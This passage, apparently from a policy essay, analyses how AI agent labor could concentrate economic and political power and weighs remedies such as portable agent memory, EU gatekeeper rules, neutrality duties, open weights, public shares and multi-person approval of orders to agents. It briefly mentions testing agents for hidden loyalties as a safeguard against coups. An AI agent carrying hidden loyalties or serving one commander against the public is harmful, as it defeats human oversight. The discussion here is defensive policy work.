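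This is a good argument against treating the outcome as automatic, but it doesn't show that resistance would succeed. Kulveit and colleagues do consider whether people would notice and coordinate, and argue that competition would make this hard. Strikes against automation are most effective while employers still need the strikers. If resistance begins only after most people have lost their jobs, they will have to rely on votes, protests and the cooperation of those who still work.

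Sienicki and Sienicki point out that the loss of influence also needn't be permanent if people can still take work back from agents. A city that lets agents run its benefits office could reverse the decision if it kept its records, its trained staff and its legal right to cancel the contract. After twenty years without trained staff, it might be unable to run the office itself, even if it could legally cancel.

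### Oil states and the intelligence curse

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, base their argument on countries that live off natural resources. They claim that governments and companies invest in people because people earn them money and can threaten their hold on power. If AI replaces most labor, the money will come from AI instead, so governments will have less reason to pay for schools and companies less reason to pay good wages. Both will neglect people unless people can still threaten their hold on power.

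Oil states get much of their revenue without taxing their citizens' work. Drago and Laine put oil at about 30% of government revenue in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. Corporate taxes made up an average of 11.5% of revenue in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, in 2022. Drago and Laine suggest watching whether the corporate tax share rises towards the oil states' figures as AI companies grow. A rise would be a useful warning sign, though it could also result from a higher tax rate.

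Economists disagree about how much oil harms democracy. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), the political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those more dependent on oil exports tended to be less democratic. He suggested that oil money lets governments keep taxes low, buy support and pay for repression, and that it can make a country richer without moving people into jobs that help them organise. Smith and Waldner's *Rethinking the Resource Curse* calls the study a landmark in a field of many hundreds of books and articles. This literature also links oil to weak bureaucracies, civil conflict and slow growth.

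Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo challenged this finding in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). They argued that comparing Saudi Arabia with Denmark doesn't show what Saudi Arabia would have been like without oil, because the two countries differ in many other ways. So they followed individual countries over much longer periods. They found that greater reliance on resources didn't generally make a country more authoritarian, and in many of their tests it was associated with slightly more democracy.

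Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014). Using Haber and Menaldo's data, they found that oil began to hold back democracy only after the 1970s, when governments in developing countries took control of their oil from foreign companies. Before that, much of the profit had gone abroad. If they are right, oil harms democracy most when the government itself gets the money.

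The Belfer Center (2026), drawing on the economist Hazem Beblawi, defines rents as income that comes from outside the country, takes little work to produce and goes mainly to the government. Today's AI revenue doesn't fit this definition well. American AI companies earn much of their revenue at home and spend heavily to produce it, and the money goes mainly to them rather than to the government. The fit would be closer if AI companies paid most of a country's taxes or the government owned them. The definition fits countries that import their agents even less, because they could lose income tax as jobs disappeared without gaining any AI profits to tax.

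Drago and Laine also report evidence that good institutions can prevent the curse. A 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. Norway had been a stable democracy with an efficient civil service for decades before it found oil, and its national fund is now worth more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 per person. The United States also had strong democratic roots long before it had an AI industry, so on this evidence it might avoid the worst effects. But Norway still needs its people to work, and they still pay taxes.

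Some autocrats also spend oil money on their people. In research that Drago and Laine quote, the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog compare Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both had resource income of slightly more than $8,000 per person a year between 1995 and 2014, and both had kept the same ruler since the 1970s. Between 1971 and 2010, deaths of young children per 1,000 births fell from 159 to 9 in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea.

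Eibl and Hertog attribute the difference to what each ruler thought was necessary to stay in power. Oman's sultan took over in 1970 during a left-wing rebellion, and better public services were one way to win support. Oman is a less reassuring example for a world with AI agents, because if agents could watch the population and staff the security forces, a ruler would have less to fear from a rebellion and so less reason to provide good public services.

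Drago and Laine expect the intelligence curse to be stronger than the resource curse because oil can pay for an army, but people still have to serve in it. They add that oil runs out, which gives rulers some reason to develop other industries, whereas AI keeps improving. The evidence from oil states supports a narrower conclusion, that a government can neglect people more easily when it doesn't need their taxes. It can't show what happens when a government doesn't need their labor or military service either, because no country has been in that position.

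### Work that might still need people

Agents can't bake bread or repair a power line without a robot. Drago and Laine accept that oil states still need people to move the oil, and that people might likewise do physical work while agents work on computers. Robots would therefore have to improve a lot before owners could do without most people. Until then, electricians and lorry drivers could stop a data centre as effectively as railway crews once stopped trains.

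Physical work protects ordinary people's bargaining power only if employers also find it hard to replace anyone who refuses to do it. If millions of former office workers want to become drivers, an employer can replace strikers more easily and offer lower wages. Employers would still need human workers, but each worker would have less power. Skilled trades that take years to learn would probably keep their leverage longer.

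Customers may also insist on people for some jobs, as parents might always want a human teacher. Drago and Laine reply that someone must still pay the teachers, and that governments would have less reason to fund schools if education no longer led to taxable work. Their reply is convincing for services that depend on public money or wages, but it is weaker if voters can still make governments pay, because parents want schools for reasons other than tax revenue.

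AI developers also need new information. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (Vincent, Prewitt and Li, 2025) proposes that journalists, researchers and artists bargain together over the use of such information. They would withhold new reporting or research from developers, much as strikers withhold labor from an employer.

A newspaper that withholds its information from a developer achieves little alone, because the developer can usually get similar information elsewhere. Even a large group has trouble withholding something that anyone can copy once it is public, and Vincent and colleagues warn that competition law may hinder joint bargaining. The group would have the most leverage with information that only its members could produce, such as local court reports, and would keep that leverage only while agents couldn't gather the information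 themselves.

### How likely the extreme outcome is

80,000 Hours considers extreme concentration likely enough to be very concerning but "far from guaranteed", and gives no overall probability. The experts it consulted disagree about whether coups, wealth or public confusion is the greatest danger. 80,000 Hours expects the three together to be worse than any one alone, because wealth can pay for political influence and a confused public is less likely to object.

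Its own evidence on timing shows how uncertain the forecasts are. In a survey of leading AI researchers, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When the survey asked about automating all occupations instead, the date was 2116. The two questions describe nearly the same achievement, so the 69-year gap suggests that the answers depend heavily on wording.

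In the March 2026 interview, Hadshar said that if AI stopped improving at that point, extreme concentration wouldn't be much of a concern, though moderate concentration would be. AI has improved a lot since then, but Hadshar was mainly concerned about systems that could do nearly all economically valuable work, including physical work, and those don't exist yet.

Jedlička expects serious conflict to begin before such systems arrive. People and governments act on what they think is coming, as customers do when they withdraw their money from a bank they believe will fail. Workers who expect to lose their leverage have a reason to strike while they still have it, and a government that fears a rival's AI has a reason to hurry. Early conflict could lead to protections that would be much harder to win later, but it could also give a government an excuse to replace workers and soldiers it no longer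 trusts.

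## What could disperse the power, and at what cost

The argument that agent labor will concentrate power depends on all four of its premises, so a remedy can work by making just one of them false. Most proposals would either give customers a way around a bottleneck or limit what its owner can do with it. A few would share out the money without changing who has control.

### Letting users take an agent's memory with them

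If the bakery could move everything its agent has learned to a rival in a few minutes, the agent's developer would find it harder to raise the price or steer orders towards its partners. The rival would also need interoperability, meaning access to the same phone features and shop accounts as the old agent. A firm's power over a layer depends on customers being unable to go around it, and portable memory and interoperability together could give them a way to do so.

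European data protection law lets people ask for a usable copy of personal data they have provided. The right belongs to individuals, so it doesn't help the bakery as a business. It also generally excludes a company's own conclusions, such as an agent's judgement that one printer often delivers late. The Digital Markets Act (DMA) goes further, but only for services the European Commission has designated. The Commission's *DMA Review* reports that people can now transfer their purchase history out of Amazon and search history out of Google, and that about 40 outside developers use the transfer tools. A new agent could therefore start with years of someone's shopping records.

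Forty developers isn't many for the whole EU, and the Commission accepts that small companies often don't know what the law offers them. Low demand could also be a problem. A study for the Commission found little interest in connecting rival social networks. Demand may be higher for agents, because a user can benefit from switching even if nobody else does.

Security is the strongest objection. An agent's memory may include customers' names, account details and private worries, and a fraudster who tricked the owner into approving one transfer would get all of it. The European Commission faced a similar problem in July 2026, when it ordered Google to share search data with rivals, including AI chatbots that offer search, from January 2027. The Commission said the data would be anonymised and Google could check recipients for serious security risks. Anonymising wouldn't work for an agent's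 memory, which is useful only because it is about one particular user.

### Where the Digital Markets Act stands

By April 2026 the Commission had designated seven companies as gatekeepers for 23 services, none of them a cloud service or a stand-alone AI agent. Within six months of designation, a company must stop favouring its own products, work with rival services and let customers move their data. Fines can reach 10% of worldwide sales, or 20% for repeated violations.

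Cloud services are closest to joining the list. In June 2026 the Commission reached a preliminary view that Amazon Web Services and Microsoft Azure should be gatekeepers, although neither meets the law's usual numerical tests. Its reasons include high switching costs and the two companies' success in keeping new AI business inside their own systems (European Commission, 2026, *Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services*). As of October, the Commission planned to make the designations final in November, though the date could slip (Stan, 2026, *EU set to name AWS and Azure DMA gatekeepers in November*).

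The Open Markets Institute's *Levelling The Playing Field for Cloud Services* supports the plan and accuses both companies of locking in customers and shutting out competitors. Amazon replies that the EU's Data Act already regulates cloud services and that more rules could deter investment. The Data Act requires cloud companies to help customers switch providers. The DMA would add a ban on companies favoring their own products, which matters to an AI developer whose cloud supplier also sells agents.

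Many of the DMA's duties were written with consumer platforms in mind, so some may fit clouds badly. The Commission is separately investigating whether they do and could adjust the duties through a delegated act, without a new law, according to Perkins Coie's *The European Commission's First Review of the Digital Markets Act*.

The DMA is harder to apply to AI agents because its list of covered services doesn't include generative AI. Many respondents to a consultation wanted it added, but the European Commission's *Review of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026) concluded in April that the law didn't need amending. The Commission is still considering whether some AI services count as virtual assistants, a category already on the list.

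ChatGPT might instead qualify as a search engine. The Commission has designated it a very large search engine under the Digital Services Act, a separate law on online risks and transparency. The resulting duties start in January 2027. Tech Policy Press' *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* suggests that after the designation, gatekeeper status "no longer looks far-fetched". *EU weighs ChatGPT as a Digital Markets Act gatekeeper*, from the software company PinMeTo, describes the gatekeeper process as an assessment, with no formal investigation yet.

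The user thresholds could exclude some powerful agents. To be designated, a service normally needs 45 million monthly users and 10,000 business users a year in the EU. An agent that handled the accounts of two million companies could have far fewer than 45 million users and still do more delegated work than a popular chatbot. The cloud cases show that the Commission can designate such a service anyway, but a full investigation takes about a year.

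### A duty to serve rivals

Suppose the bakery's agent comes from a start-up that rents its model from Anthropic, which also sells agents. Anthropic could raise the start-up's price, slow its requests or cut it off. *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners* (Ramzanali and Wheeler, 2026) proposes a neutrality rule against this. Model providers couldn't discriminate unjustly in price, speed or quality, cut off a customer for competing with them, or use customers' data to copy their products. Ownership of the models would stay as concentrated as before, but the owners would find it harder to use their control to gain power over the businesses that depend on them.

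In mid-2025 Anthropic cut off access to Claude for Windsurf, which makes a programming agent, after reports that OpenAI might buy the company. One of Anthropic's co-founders said it would be "odd" to sell Claude to a company moving closer to a rival. Windsurf stayed in business because it could still offer other models, but many start-ups face a similar risk. In the summer 2025 group at Y Combinator, which funds and trains start-ups, nine in ten companies had built their business around AI, and nearly all of those relied on Anthropic, OpenAI or Google.

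In the United States, neutrality rules for AI models are still proposals. Ramzanali and Wheeler think the existing bans in the EU's Digital Markets Act would suit the problem in Europe, but those bans don't apply to companies just because they provide AI models.

Even a rule that everyone pays the same price may not protect the start-up. Suppose a provider charges $8 a task for a model that costs $3 a task to run, and turning the output into finished bookkeeping costs either company another $2. The start-up must charge at least $10. If the provider sells its own agent for $9, its agent division loses $1 a task on paper, but the company makes $4. It would have made $5 by supplying the start-up, so it gives up $1 to win a customer who may be worth more later. To prevent this, a regulator would have to check that the gap between the provider's two prices covers a rival's cost of finishing the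 work.

A strict duty to serve everyone could also remove a useful check. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans, and a duty like the one imposed on railroads might have forced it to accept. Ramzanali and Wheeler would ban only "unjust" discrimination, which would still allow safety limits that apply to all customers. Courts would have to decide whether a refusal protects the public or the provider's own agents.

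### Separating models from the agents that run on them

Separation would leave the provider with no agent of its own to favour. In the bookkeeping example, an independent agent company would really pay $8 for the model and couldn't survive selling at $9. The 1984 break-up of AT&T had a similar effect on equipment purchases, and *After the AI Crash* proposes a form of separation for AI.

This might cost the bakery more at first, since its bookkeeping would be at least $10 instead of $9 until competition among model makers lowered the $8 price. A company that owns both parts can also use an agent's mistakes to improve the model, which is harder for two companies linked only by a contract. There is also no obvious line between the two parts, because developers now train models to browse, write code and use tools, which orchestration software used to manage.

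Neither the EU nor the United States requires AI companies to separate these businesses. The EU's Digital Markets Act lets the European Commission order structural changes only after repeated violations, and the US judge in the Google search case refused to make the company sell its browser.

### Open weights, public computers and agents that users control

Open-weight models address the bottleneck more directly, because a customer who has the files can keep using them without the developer's permission. Start-ups, many businesses and campaigners such as Mozilla support these models, which remain legal in the United States. However, users still need chips to run them.

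Public computing power could make access to chips less concentrated. The EU plans to put around 100,000 advanced processors in each of its AI gigafactories, so five of them would have about 500,000. OpenAI used the equivalent of 1.7 million of Nvidia's older H100 chips at the end of 2025. Newer chips do more work than an H100, so the difference is smaller than it looks, but Europe would share its processors among many users, while OpenAI had all of its own. A public cloud would probably do more for universities, hospitals and small developers than for anyone trying to match OpenAI. It would also let a government decide who gets computing time.

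With an open-weight model and affordable computers, the bakery could run an agent that acts only for its owner, like the agent advocates that Kapoor and colleagues propose. This would weaken a platform's power to choose what the bakery sees. Shops could still block the agent, since the Ninth Circuit's Perplexity ruling didn't oblige them to admit agents, but Zhang and Xu's right to delegate would. Most users would still have to find, pay for and maintain such an agent, which is a lot to ask of someone who already has a free agent on their phone.

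### Taxes and public shares

Taxes and public shares would spread the income from agent labor without making any of the four premises false. They address the weaker conclusion, that agents shift income from workers to owners even in a competitive market. Governments already tax company profits, so a higher rate would need little new administration, although companies can move profits abroad.

Public ownership would give citizens a stake in companies as well as a payment. In 2021 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed that large companies give a national fund shares worth 2.5% of their market value each year. If the fund kept all the shares, it would own about a fifth of each company after ten years. The US government already owns shares in the chip maker Intel. It took a stake of nearly 10% in August 2025, without a seat on the board.

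The Open Markets Institute opposes government stakes in AI companies, calling them "fundamentally unworkable" in *The Corner Newsletter* (2026). A government that profits from a company's market power has less reason to curb that power. If the public shares carry votes, officials gain command over the company's agents, which is dangerous if officials are the people who might misuse them. If the shares carry no votes, the public receives dividends but has no say in how the company is run.

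The payments also depend on how competitive the market is. In Goldstein and Salib's scenario, where four AI companies each take in $10 trillion at a 1% profit margin, a 10% public stake in all four would earn $40 billion a year, or about $120 for each American. At a 20% margin, it would earn $800 billion, or more than $2,300 each, but customers would pay for it through higher prices. A government that made the market competitive should therefore expect little from its shares and would need a broader tax to replace lost wages.

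### Bargaining over data

Vincent and colleagues propose that journalists, researchers and artists bargain together, which would challenge the premise that owners no longer need people's cooperation. It would also raise the income of those who have something scarce to withhold. US antitrust law partly exempts unions and farm cooperatives, but generally not freelance writers or news publishers.

News publishers have tried a version of this with older platforms. A 2021 Australian law let them bargain jointly with Google and Meta, and both companies soon signed deals. When Canada passed a similar law in 2023, Meta stopped showing news there instead of paying. An AI developer could likewise do without a group's new work if users didn't miss it much.

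### Limiting who can command agents

A competitive market with portable memory could still leave one minister in command of every agent in a tax office. Preventing that requires rules inside the organisation. For example, sensitive orders might need approval from several people in different bodies, with a record that courts and legislators can read, and outside inspectors could test the agents for hidden loyalties. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar support safeguards of this kind against coups. Officials lose the power to refuse orders when agents take over their work, and these safeguards restore some of it.

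Suppose five people can authorise an order and each has a 5% chance of agreeing to an unlawful one. If one approval is enough, the chance that the order goes through is about 23%. If three must agree, it falls to about 0.1%. Requiring all five would lower it further, but if each person is available only 90% of the time, a lawful emergency order would fail 41% of the time. If only three were required, it would fail less than 1% of the time.

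These figures apply only if the five decide independently. If the minister appoints all of them, one corrupt minister may be enough. Someone who controls the approval software could also remove the rule. The approvers therefore need different employers, and nobody should be able to change the software alone.

Few laws limit how a company uses AI agents internally. A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires the largest AI developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, including those from using models internally, and protects employees who report such risks. It doesn't specify how many people must approve an order to AI agents. The owners of a private company can direct most of what its agents do under their general right to direct its assets.

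### When dispersal makes agents more dangerous

An agent that can find weaknesses in a bank's software is useful to both the bank and a thief. The company that hosts a model can watch for misuse, suspend accounts or withdraw the model, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 in June. Once a model's weights are published, nobody can recall them, and users can train away the safeguards. Open-weight models are roughly six or seven months behind the leading closed models at hacking, so defenders have about that long to fix the flaws a closed model can find before an open one can find them too. That might be too little time for a small hospital with old equipment, even if a large bank could manage it.

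Inspectors can also oversee five developers more easily than 500. But a government that can supervise five companies can also shut off their models as quickly as the June order did. That speed is valuable if a model is dangerous, but it also lets officials act before anyone can stop them if they have misread the evidence or want something else from the company.

Safety rules can also protect the largest developers from competition. A required test that cost $5 million would take less than 0.01% of Anthropic's annualised revenue of more than $65 billion, but a quarter of the revenue of a start-up that earns $20 million. Lawmakers can exempt small companies, and California's law reserves its heaviest duties for developers with revenue above $500 million. But an exempt company could build a dangerous model, and this becomes more likely as imitation gets cheaper.

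Dispersing power conflicts with safety most when developers publish model weights. Portable memory and neutrality duties can bring in more competitors while leaving each model with a developer that can monitor it, and taxes don't spread dangerous abilities at all. Someone who fears both misuse and concentrated power could support these remedies first and make the publication of new weights depend on what the model can do.

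### The dispute over a coordinated slowdown

In September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that they wanted to slow development of their models to improve safety, as Loupia (2026) reports in *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*. AI companies also asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption from antitrust law so that they could slow down together, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

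A serious argument supports such an exemption. A developer that slows down alone loses customers to those that don't, so developers might keep racing even if they would all prefer a slower pace. An agreement would solve this, but competitors that agree to delay better products also look like a cartel. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports a suit alleging that the four companies had already coordinated a slowdown, which could have harmed paying subscribers.

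Law360's headline indicates that the Trump administration sees the request for an antitrust exemption as an attempt by leading AI companies to protect themselves from competition. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that want both this exemption and more safety regulation, according to *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

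A company that thinks its technology is dangerous could consistently want both a law and an agreement. A slowdown that bound only the leaders would be a poor way to protect their position, because it would help their rivals catch up. Suspicion of the leaders' motives is more reasonable if the agreement also bound smaller developers, or if the talks let the leaders share their plans and prices.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) reports that most of the antitrust experts it consulted in November opposed a formal exemption but saw value in guidance from the agencies. Some feared that Congress would write a rule that technology would soon make obsolete, and one pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another preferred government regulation, arguing that major developers have shown they don't act on incentives to prevent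 harm. The Chamber, a business lobby, doesn't name the experts or say how many held each view.

In a 1978 Supreme Court case cited by one respondent, a society of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low prices would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court rejected this defence because antitrust law doesn't let competitors argue that competition itself is harmful. AI developers could probably still agree on shared safety tests or exchange warnings about attacks, but an agreement to delay every new model for six months would be much harder to defend.

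Guidance would protect companies less than an exemption would, because customers could still sue. In a business review letter, the Justice Department tells a company only whether it currently intends to challenge a plan, and the threat of private lawsuits is part of what worries the companies. As a middle option, Congress could limit the damages. Under an existing law, research ventures that register with the government pay only the actual damages if they lose an antitrust case, instead of three times as much.

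The companies would also need a way to catch cheating, which broke up many railroad pools. A law that limited the pace of development for every domestic developer would avoid the antitrust problem and give inspectors power to enforce the limit. It would be slow to pass, though, and wouldn't bind developers in China.

### What each remedy would reach

| Remedy | Income from agents | Access to markets | Command over agents |
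|---|---|---|---|
| Portable memory and interoperability | Indirectly, through lower prices | Yes | No |
| Neutrality duties | Indirectly | Yes | No |
| Separation | Indirectly | Yes | Partly, by dividing it between companies |
| Open weights and public computing | Indirectly | Partly; users may still need a platform to reach customers | Yes, for those who run their own models |
| Agents that users control | Indirectly | Partly; shops can still block them | Yes, for each user's own agent |
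| Taxes | Yes | No | No |
| Public shares | Yes | No | Only if the shares carry votes |
| Bargaining over data | Yes, for people with scarce information | No | No |
| Limits on who gives orders | No | No | Yes |
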